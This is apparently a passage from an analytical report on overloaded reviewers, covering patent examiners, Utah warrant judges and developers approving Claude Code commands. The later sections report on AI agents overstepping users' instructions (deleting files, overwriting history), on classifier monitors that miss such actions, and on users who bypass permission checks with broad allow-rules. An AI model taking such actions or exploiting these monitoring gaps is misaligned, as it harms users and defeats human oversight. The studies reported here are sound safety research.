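| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

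Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, because differences between senior and junior examiners might reflect lenient people being more likely to win promotion. They collected records of 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012, and worked out the grades of about 9,000 examiners.

Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within groups of eight to fifteen examiners who cover the same technology, so a promotion should not change the quality of the applications an examiner receives. As a check, the study measured the share of applications from large organizations and the share from applicants that had already filed in Europe or Japan. Examiners cannot influence either share, and neither changed much with promotion.

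Experience is a more serious alternative explanation, since examiners gain it as they move up in grade. But examiners aren't all promoted after the same number of years, so Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of experience from that of promotion. They found that an examiner's grant rate jumps at each promotion from GS-12 up and eventually declines if the examiner stays at that grade. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more granted patents at a rate more than five percentage points lower than when they arrived. If experience were making examiners more lenient, the rate should have kept rising between promotions. Higher pay doesn't explain the jumps either, because examiners also get raises within a grade without losing any review time.

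Looser supervision is harder to rule out as a cause. The last two promotions in the table also let examiners sign off on more of their own work, and supervisors may informally relax their checks before that. But grants also rose at the earlier promotions, which didn't change the formal rules on supervision.

These results depend most on examiners who spend several years at one grade, which is uncommon in the lower grades. The estimates are therefore less certain for examiners who are promoted quickly.

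### Which checks the examiners dropped

The pattern of refusals also suggests a shortage of time. An examiner needs one earlier document that covers the invention to refuse a patent because the invention isn't new. Refusing it as obvious takes longer, because the examiner usually has to piece together several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

Obviousness made up about 45 per cent of the grounds for refusal on average, and its share fell by five percentage points between examiner grades GS-7 and GS-14. Other kinds of refusal levelled out. This suggests time pressure more than laziness, since a lazy examiner with plenty of time might have cut back on everything, not just the slowest work.

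Examiners also seem to have searched less. On average, they supplied 55 per cent of the prior art listed on a granted patent, and applicants supplied the rest. The examiners' share fell by two to five percentage points with the same promotions. Frakes and Wasserman call this a crude measure, partly because it covers only successful applications.

Senior examiners' higher grant rate could mean that they allow more bad patents, or that junior examiners, who have more time, refuse more good inventions. To test this, the study used about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices had allowed 44 per cent of them. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to be allowed by both foreign offices than patents granted by GS-7 examiners.

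This gap understates how weak the extra patents were, because the average also includes the patents that the examiners would have granted anyway. Suppose promotions raise an examiner's grants from 54 to 72 per 100 applications, which is close to the larger estimate. The 18 extra patents are a quarter of the new total, so to pull the average down by seven points they must fall short of the others by

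$$\frac{7 \text{ points}}{18/72} = 28 \text{ points.}$$

The calculation assumes that examiner promotions affect inventions filed in all three places the same way they affect the rest, which may not be true. Foreign examiners also make mistakes, and Frakes and Wasserman do not claim that all the extra patents were invalid. But the evidence is fairly strong that less time led examiners to approve weaker applications, and that the effect was substantial. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7.

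On a fixed budget, the office can't give examiners those hours without examining fewer applications and adding to the backlog. Frakes and Wasserman roughly estimated that the savings on lawsuits would more than cover the extra salaries, contrary to an earlier argument that it was cheaper to let the courts deal with the few bad patents that anyone fights over.

### Objections, and the hours since then

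Frakes and Wasserman later based a policy proposal for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, on their findings. They recommended giving examiners more time, changing the office's fees, and limiting repeat applications for the same invention. Repeat applications matter because an examiner's work may continue after a refusal but ends with a grant.

The trade press had some doubts. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) described fewer bad patents as the professors' "hope" and quoted the objection that nobody could expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000 when patent challenges were "rigged" against the patent owner. The objection is a reasonable warning against judging examiners by the results of later challenges, but it doesn't affect the comparison with Europe and Japan, which used other examiners' decisions.

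The office has since both increased and reduced the time it gives examiners. It had already added two hours per application in 2010. Consultants interviewed its staff that year, and one junior examiner told them, "I'm essentially fighting for my life." In written answers to the Senate, the USPTO said that in October 2019 it began giving all examiners extra time for applications with features such as great length or many claims. It also gave more time to examiners with the smallest allotments and planned a further increase for October 2020.

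Promotion from GS-7 to GS-14 still cuts an examiner's hours per case roughly in half. According to slides from the USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), the standard allotment at GS-12 ranges from about 19 to 35 hours, depending on the technology. The office divides that figure by 0.7 for a GS-7 and by 1.35 for a GS-14. For technologies with the shortest allotment, that gives about 27 hours and 14 hours.

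In October 2025 the USPTO raised the output it expects for a "fully successful" rating from 95 to 100 per cent of the target. An examiner who only just met the old threshold must now do about 5 per cent more work in the same time to keep that rating. The most senior examiners, at GS-15, also have a higher target, and examiners get less extra time to read the documents that applicants disclose. Robertson (2025), in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow*, reported that some examiners expected patent quality to slip.

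The earlier study suggests that examiners are right about the direction of the effect, although they have an obvious reason to dislike higher targets. This change alone may have a small effect. A 5 per cent cut in hours might raise the grant rate by a percentage point or so, since a promotion cuts hours by two or three times as much and raised the rate by about one to four points.

The USPTO also now requires supervisors to look at every first decision by senior examiners before it goes out, and to do four in-depth reviews per examiner each quarter instead of two. For a supervisor with 12 examiners, the in-depth reviews alone rise from 24 to 48 a quarter, so supervisors could end up as rushed as the people they check. But the USPTO is also hiring examiners and giving them AI tools, which may recover some of the lost search time.

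### Three-minute warrants in Utah

Judges who review search warrants work much faster than patent examiners. A police officer who wants a warrant submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause to believe a search will find evidence of a crime. In Utah, officers file affidavits electronically, and the system records to the second when the judge opens each one and when the judge decides.

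*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzes 33,465 of these reviews by nearly 120 judges from March 2017 to January 2020. The table shows how long the reviews took, in minutes and seconds.

| Outcome | Reviews | A tenth took at most | A quarter took at most | Half took at most | Three-quarters took at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 1:37 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
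| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 4:15 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 1:31 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 1:41 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

Judges approved 93 per cent of applications at the first attempt and 98 per cent eventually, excluding those withdrawn. One of the study's leaders told UConn Today (*UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, 2026) that judges had approved more than 3,000 warrants in less than a minute each. Judges spent at most the recorded time reading, because it also includes preparing the warrant and clicking through the system.

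Judges took more than twice as long to deny a warrant as to approve one. De Figueiredo and colleagues think judges open an affidavit expecting to approve the warrant and finish quickly if it looks normal. Some of the difference may come from paperwork, since a judge who denies a warrant has to give a reason.

The figures don't clearly support the simplest explanation for the short reviews, that judges had too many warrants. Submissions rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 in 2019, but the busiest district, which includes Salt Lake County, handled about 15 a day over the whole period. At three minutes each, that is 45 minutes' work, usually for one on-call judge. The same judge also handled arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, often at night, so time may still have been short. The analysis of review times doesn't test whether judges sped up on busy days.

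Warrant reviews were also short before electronic filing. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a study of 84 warrant proceedings in 1980 that found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that the inconvenience of seeking out a judge was useful because it discouraged officers from applying without a strong case. Electronic filing may therefore have changed which applications judges receive more than how long they spend on each one.

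### The case for fast judges

A three-minute review could be good enough for several reasons. Probable cause is a fairly low standard. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges put the certainty it requires at about 45 per cent on average. Officers also learn what judges will accept, and have little reason to submit an application that they will reject. If nearly all the affidavits are sound, a careful judge would also have a high approval rate.

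Judges also don't need to read every word. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, so a judge would have to read about 346 words a minute to finish it in the median time of 2 minutes 50 seconds. An average adult reads nonfiction at 238. But only about 465 words in a typical affidavit set out the facts of the case, and a judge who skipped the standard wording and the officer's qualifications could read the facts at an ordinary pace in two minutes.

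De Figueiredo and colleagues tested several of these arguments. Excluding drunk-driving warrants, which are short and repetitive, raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds. Removing second attempts added three seconds, and removing near-identical affidavits lowered the median slightly. Even when they counted only the factual passages, many reviews were too short for a judge to have read those passages at 650 words a minute, which is closer to scanning than reading.

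A judge who reads the facts should generally take longer when there are more of them. In Utah, the correlation between the length of the facts and the review time was only 0.066, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. After adjustment for the judge, the district and the type of warrant, there was a clearer link with the length of the whole affidavit: review time rose by about one minute for every 600 words. Judges who had served longer were faster, which could reflect either skill or fatigue.

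The differences between judges are also hard to explain by efficiency alone. Within one district, the slowest judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest, and a few judges had a median review time of around one minute. Some judges approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80 per cent. Police officers admitted holding back applications until a more favorable judge came on duty, much as offshore operators had called one permit office after another.

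There is good evidence that judges skimmed many affidavits, but we don't know how many warrants they should have refused. De Figueiredo and colleagues had no independent measure of which affidavits met the standard, and they couldn't compare approved affidavits with denied ones because they couldn't obtain the text of the denied ones. They read a random sample of approved warrants closely and found some that were unconstitutionally vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors. Those cases prove that judges approved some bad warrants, but reading every approved warrant that closely would have taken too long.

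Longer reviews would not catch every bad warrant. Before police killed Breonna Taylor in her Louisville home in 2020, a judge had reportedly signed five no-knock warrants, including the one for her home, in 12 minutes. Investigators later found that officers had lied under oath, which a judge could easily miss even after an hour with the affidavit. But a careful reader could have noticed that the affidavit offered little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, which a no-knock warrant requires.

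### How far this carries over to hazard review

The patent study gives better evidence of cause and effect because it followed the same examiners as their hours fell and compared their decisions with those of better-funded offices. The examiners approved more applications, and weaker ones, even as they gained experience, so it is hard to argue that experienced reviewers can always cope with a cut in time.

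The size of the effect does not carry over to engineering change review. An examiner who drops from 20 hours to ten is in a very different position from an engineer who drops from 30 minutes to 15. The patent office also refuses about a third of applications, so its grant rate has plenty of room to rise. At a plant where nearly all requests are sound, the approval rate could rise only slightly, even if rushed reviewers let through twice as many dangerous changes.

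Another difference is that the law presumes in favor of the applicant, while a plant's rules forbid a change until someone approves it. In practice, though, objecting often takes more work than signing, as it would under Irving Oil's plan to make reviewers explain any risk they called intolerable.

The type of check that examiners dropped is probably the most useful warning for plants. Many hazards, like the grounds for an obviousness refusal, only appear when someone puts several documents together. At Williams Geismar, a reviewer had to connect the new valves with the relief device on top of the column and the temperature of the hot water. A missing signature, by contrast, is visible on a single form. If engineers respond to pressure as patent examiners did, they will keep finding missing signatures long after they stop finding hazards like the one at Geismar. This is an inference from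 patents, and nobody has tested it on change requests.

The Utah judges' working conditions are closer to those of a busy plant reviewer. They see many similar, mostly sound documents written by people who want approval, and they seldom learn what happened afterwards. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states, defendants got physical evidence thrown out in only 0.69 per cent. A plant's pre-startup review, by contrast, can expose a bad approval within weeks if someone does it properly.

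Utah's records also show what plant managers could learn from timestamps. If an engineer approves a 40-page hazard study one minute after first opening it, the managers know the engineer did not read it, even if the change turns out to be safe.

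## Developers approving an AI agent's commands: the 2026 test with 1,053 people

In a test that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026, about six in seven people supervising Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved a clearly dangerous command. The organisers had planted the command themselves, so they knew that reviewers should have refused it, whereas nobody knows how many of Utah's three-minute warrants the judges should have refused.

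### Prompts, plans and approval rates

Claude Code takes an instruction in plain language, such as "fix the failing test", and carries it out by reading files, editing code and running commands on the developer's computer. In March 2026 it still asked permission by default for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The developer sees the proposed command and approves or refuses it.

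Most of these commands are routine, like running tests. But a single command can delete a database or upload a password, and a developer who later reads the finished code may see no trace of it. The requests come much faster than at a refinery. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner complains that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of the prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Refusals had therefore fallen by more than half, from 7 per cent to 3 per cent. Users may have been paying less attention, but newer models may also have been proposing fewer bad commands.

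Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting, and users rejected 39 per cent of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, but a plan also gives a developer much more to disagree with, and rejecting one over a design preference doesn't show that the developer would spot a dangerous plan.

The 97 per cent figure doesn't prove that users are careless either. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automated reviewer that approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it still stopped 90.3 per cent of the cases in a synthetic test of agents overstepping their instructions.

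### One planted command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. This seeded test changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command never ran.

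The company compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. It reported the totals and the two cells where the testers and the classifier disagreed. The other two cells follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
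| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 12 to 16), compared with 89 per cent for auto mode.

The testers would have added little as a second check alongside auto mode. They refused 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Together, auto mode and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

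### Fewer catches in long sessions

Testers stopped the planted command about 17 per cent of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like review fatigue, and the test comes closer to measuring it directly than any of the earlier cases.

But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. If the vendor chose at random when to show the command, the groups should have been similar, and the long run of prompts would be the most likely cause of the drop. Anthropic says only that the swap came partway through, not whether the timing was random.

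Without random timing, the late group could have contained more people who were careless from the start. Someone who approves everything instantly gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads them, and so is more likely to reach the fiftieth. Even random timing would not fully solve this if some testers finished before their planted command was due.

The drop is less likely to have happened because the later commands were harder to recognize, since auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The size of the drop is uncertain because the company doesn't report how many testers were in the late group. If two of 40 late testers refused the command, the rate would be 5 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 17 per cent.

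Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as the early group, who had seen relatively few prompts when the dangerous command appeared, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. More than 80 per cent would still have approved a dangerous command.

### A project nobody owned

The testers had little reason to care about the code. They worked in an environment set up for the study, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in it was worth protecting. They also didn't know which files mattered, as an owner would. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than they are at work.

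It is unclear how expert the participants were. The article calls them "paid professional testers", but they are "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). The article doesn't list the planted commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was.

How often the testers refused harmless commands is also unknown. If they refused about 3 per cent of them, as ordinary users did, the late group's 5 per cent was barely better than refusing at random.

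Anthropic designed the test to compare auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. The test did not include experienced engineers carefully reviewing commands on a system they were responsible for. Anthropic also had an interest in a low score for the testers because it wanted to replace the prompts. It published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, and readers have only its summary of the method.

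These are good reasons to doubt that 13.6 per cent is right for developers at work, but the gap is so wide that they cast less doubt on the ranking. Even if developers on real projects caught four times the share that the testers did, they would catch 54 per cent, well short of 89 per cent.

### What independent studies found

People did much better in an experiment with fewer prompts and more bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse every action stopped 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.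 They also approved 94 per cent of the actions the task required, so they weren't refusing everything.

Participants spent about eight seconds on each action. But the prompts were in plain language, and a reviewer who finds something wrong with more than a third of requests has good reason to keep reading. By contrast, a developer may see 100 harmless commands before a bad one.

Yan also tested whether people do better when software removes some of the safe requests. For another 44 participants, a model approved eight actions automatically, leaving ten prompts, seven of them for overreach. This group stopped 53.9 per cent of the overreaching actions, which is no sign of improvement. A day of 18 prompts may have been too short to tire anyone, in which case a shorter list would have had little fatigue to reduce.

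In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6 per cent of 303 participants noticed that an attacker had compromised the agent they were working with. They were judging the agent's work rather than approving its commands, so the rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, but it shows that very low detection rates also occur in academic studies.

Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervising agents that operated a screen were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But the screen was split between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and participants who switched between the two often missed what the agent did.

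Developers report being more careful than Anthropic's test suggests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, and 76.6 per cent said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But 33.6 per cent said they skimmed requests, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

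In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61 per cent, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70 per cent against 43). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

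### Users who removed the prompts

Developers can avoid prompts by writing an allow-rule, which approves every command of a certain kind in advance, or by switching to a mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that this share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

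Many of these rules are much broader than they look. A developer who is tired of approving small scripts in the programming language Python might allow every command that begins with "python". But a Python script can delete files or send them anywhere, so the rule permits nearly everything. Anthropic reports that 43 per cent had rules like this and another 5 per cent allowed any shell command, though it's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

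The company also found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97 per cent approval rate covers only the prompts that people still received, so it excludes commands that ran without one.

Trębacz and colleagues describe the same behavior at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed all commands beginning with "python". The number of approval prompts may explain why. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval, and the automated reviewer rejected only seven of those. A developer would have had to answer about 100 prompts for each action the reviewer rejected.

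*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt had appeared but contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. More time to review that request would help only if the developer used it to open the script.

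Writing a broad allow-rule exempts requests from review, much as calling a plant modification a "replacement in kind" exempts it, but software companies can at least count the rules.

### The classifier's own misses

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. So for many users, the classifier has replaced the person as the first reviewer.

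Auto mode's 89 per cent catch rate comes from planted commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent, so the result is statistically compatible with the 11 per cent that auto mode missed in August.

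The real cases were different because an agent that oversteps is usually working on the user's task, and its commands look like reasonable steps towards finishing it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

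The company could have caught more of these actions by accepting more false alarms. The classifier works in two stages, a quick filter followed by slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of the real cases but blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent and raised the misses to 17 per cent.

An independent test gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 that were allowed. When the test was repeated, the number it missed ranged from 10 to 16 of the same 24 actions. The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code missed 93 and 80 per cent of out-of-scope actions, respectively.

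The tasks were deliberately ambiguous. A user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67 to 8 per cent and its false blocks from 42 to 2 per cent. The test didn't include human reviewers, but a person who didn't know the rule would presumably have struggled too.

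Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because an AI model graded the sessions and because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

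Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. In its March account, the company said auto mode was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes. The 1,053-person test doesn't contradict this advice, because it didn't measure careful review. But many people may not review carefully when the stakes are high. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, for six of the seven types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

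## What the cases share, where they differ, and why detection falls

A refinery engineer may have days to consider a new valve, while a developer may approve an agent's command within seconds. The table compares these cases with the others, showing what failed in each and how strong the evidence is that volume was the cause.

| Case | Volume | Reviewers | What gave way | Evidence of harm | Link to volume |
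|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valves at Williams Geismar | Unknown | Managers from six departments | Order: approval came after start-up | Explosion that killed two people | None shown |
| Irving Oil refinery | About 500 requests a quarter | 28 disciplines, with a few overloaded experts | Choice of reviewer; approvers stopped reading the reviews | Approvals despite intolerable risk, but no reported accident | Weak: the opinion of people who ran the system |
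| Well permits in New Orleans | About 41 requests a week, ten more than the office could process | Two engineers for jobs on existing wells | Waiting; choice of reviewer | None found in the backlogged permits; Macondo's permits went to someone else | Strong for the queue, none for bad approvals |
| Research ethics boards | Over 2,000 reviews a year at each of the busiest boards | About 20 members per busy board | Time per study | Nobody measured it | Fairly strong for time, untested for missed risks |
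| US patent examiners | Hours per case halve between junior and senior grades | About 9,000 examiners | Time per application | Weaker patents | Strong: the study followed the same people |
| Search warrants in Utah | 33,465 reviews in nearly three years | Nearly 120 judges | Time per warrant; choice of judge | Some bad warrants in a sample | Weak: reviews were just as short in 1980 |
| Claude Code testers | Sometimes more than 50 prompts a session | 1,053 people, each working alone | Attention | 86 per cent approved a planted command, which never ran | Moderate: catches fell in long sessions |

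The cases with the worst harm have the weakest evidence that the volume of requests was to blame. Investigators studied Geismar and Macondo in great detail because people died, but they did not show that too many requests caused the bad approvals. The best evidence about reviewers' time comes from patents, where a mistake costs money. None of the cases shows a surge of requests leading to worse reviews and then to an accident.

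How review suffers under overload seems to depend on which deadlines the institution cannot move. A research board has a fixed meeting, so each study gets fewer minutes. The New Orleans office could and did leave requests in the queue. At Geismar, the plant restarted on schedule and the paperwork came later. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, but it suggests looking first at whatever deadline the reviewers cannot change.

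### Forty hours spread over more requests

A simple model shows why detection should fall even if every reviewer stays alert and honest. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real plant.

The model borrows from the mathematics of searching for ships. Shubert (1975), in *Modeling a Random Search*, sets out the classic formula of the mathematician B. O. Koopman. A searcher travels a distance $L$ through an area $A$ and detects anything within a strip of width $W$. Divide the path into $n$ short pieces, each with a chance $WL/nA$ of finding the target. If the pieces are independent, the chance of missing the target on all of them is

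$$\left(1-\frac{WL}{nA}\right)^n \to e^{-WL/A} \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows.}$$

At a constant speed, $L$ is proportional to time, so the chance of finding the target within $t$ minutes is $1 - e^{-kt}$. For a change request, $k$ is the rate at which a reviewer would come across the fault. The first minutes add the most to the chance of finding it, because by later minutes the reviewer may already have found it.

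Now suppose reviewers have $T$ minutes a month and divide them equally among $N$ requests, of which a share $p$ are faulty. On average they catch

$$pN\left(1-e^{-kT/N}\right).$$

The plant described at the start has 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of reviewers' time. We assume that 2 per cent of requests are faulty and that $k$ is 1/30, so a half-hour review has a 63 per cent chance of finding the fault in a faulty request.

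| Requests a month | Time for each | Chance of finding a fault | Faulty requests | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 minutes | 63% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 800 | 3 minutes | 9.5% | 16 | 1.5 | 14.5 |
| 8,000 | 18 seconds | 1.0% | 160 | 1.6 | 158 |

Reviewers catch slightly more faults, but the number they miss rises from less than one a month to 158. A manager who counts only the catches would think things were improving.

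Suppose a share $p$ of requests contain a fault, and each minute of a very short review has a chance $k$ of exposing a fault that is there. Each minute then yields $pk$ catches, or one per 1,500 minutes. The reviewers have only $T$ = 2,400 minutes, so catches can never exceed $pkT$, which is 1.6 here. More requests bring more faults but don't raise this limit, because the reviewers have no more time to find them.

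Suppose instead that the plant keeps the half-hour review and lets the other requests wait. Reviewers then decide 80 requests a month, however many arrive, catching 1.0 fault and missing 0.6. They would catch 1.5 by rushing through 800, but keeping the half-hour review is still much safer, because the faulty requests in the queue haven't changed anything in the plant. Of the changes that go ahead, about 0.7 per cent are faulty with half-hour reviews and 1.8 per cent with rushed ones, compared with 2 per cent with no review at all.

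When a plant protects review time, its queue grows. At 800 requests a month, the queue grows by 720 a month and holds nine years' work after a year. At 8,000 a month, it would hold 99 years' work after a year. No plant would tolerate that for long, so protecting review time only gives the plant a chance to reduce the intake or add reviewers before people start bypassing the system.

The result also depends on what the extra requests are like. If the plant goes from 80 requests to 800 by adding 720 perfectly sound ones, there are still only 1.6 faulty requests a month, but reviewers who divide their time equally now catch 0.15 of them instead of 1.0. Harmless requests can do a lot of damage by using up attention. (Sorting requests by risk changes this calculation, and belongs with the remedies.)

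Two of the model's assumptions probably lead it to overestimate how much rushed reviewers catch. The first is that opening a file takes no time. If each request takes a minute before any useful reading starts, 2,400 requests a month use up the entire 40 hours and the reviewers catch nothing.

Second, a reviewer in the model can find a fault in a single step, but the fault at Geismar showed only when someone put several facts together. If the reviewer must find one fact before looking for the second, and each search takes 30 minutes on average, expected catches fall from 0.42 a month at 80 requests to 0.07 at 800 and 0.008 at 8,000. This fits the behavior of the patent examiners, who cut back most on refusals that required combining several documents.

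The independence assumption is also doubtful. Koopman (1956), in *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection*, treated separate glimpses as essentially independent trials. Shubert objected that a moving searcher can't be in unrelated places from one moment to the next, and in his one-dimensional model the chance of detection at first rises with the square root of time. That would make short looks more valuable and remove the ceiling, at least until the looks became too short to be useful. The catch rate would still fall as requests grew. Neither model covers a reviewer who lacks the expertise to recognize the fault, however long they read.

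### Faults that reviewers seldom see

The reviewer in the model is equally alert whether half the requests are faulty or one in a thousand, but real people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

Psychologists study this with visual search, in which people look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. Wolfe and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments that changed only how often the target appeared, people missed about 10 per cent of targets when they were common and 30 or 40 per cent when they were rare.

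Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison set searches in which about half the images contained a target against searches in which 1 to 30 per cent did, most often 2 to 5 per cent. They separated two possible causes of a miss. One is sensitivity, or how well a person can tell a target from everything else. The other is the criterion, or how much evidence a person wants before saying a target is there.

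The criterion moved 1.8 standard deviations towards "absent" (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. So people could still tell targets from non-targets, but had become much more willing to decide that there was nothing to find. Expertise made no detectable difference, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same problem in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

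Detection seems to depend on how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game with 78 illegal items, in which players spotted 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the 30 that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A plant where 2 per cent of requests are faulty might therefore have a worse problem than that figure suggests, because missing technical details might make up most of the 2 per cent, while a blocked relief path might turn up once in several years.

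These percentages may not apply directly to change requests. Spotting a knife in a picture takes seconds, and most of the experiments used ordinary volunteers with nothing at stake. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons, and smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean journals published the more striking results.

The shift was also larger, by about one standard deviation, when experimenters told people after every image whether they were right. Someone who hears "correct, nothing there" a hundred times quickly learns not to expect a target. Engineers rarely get feedback after signing a form, so the effect is probably smaller for them than in the laboratory.

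Without feedback, people can also drift the other way. In some experiments, when one category of item became rare, the people sorting the items began to stretch that category to cover milder cases. A reviewer who almost never sees a serious hazard might likewise start objecting to trivial ones. Research boards that kept sending back consent forms for rewording would fit this pattern, although nobody has tested whether it happened there. If reviewers do drift this way, a steady rate of objections is even weaker evidence of effective review than it seems.

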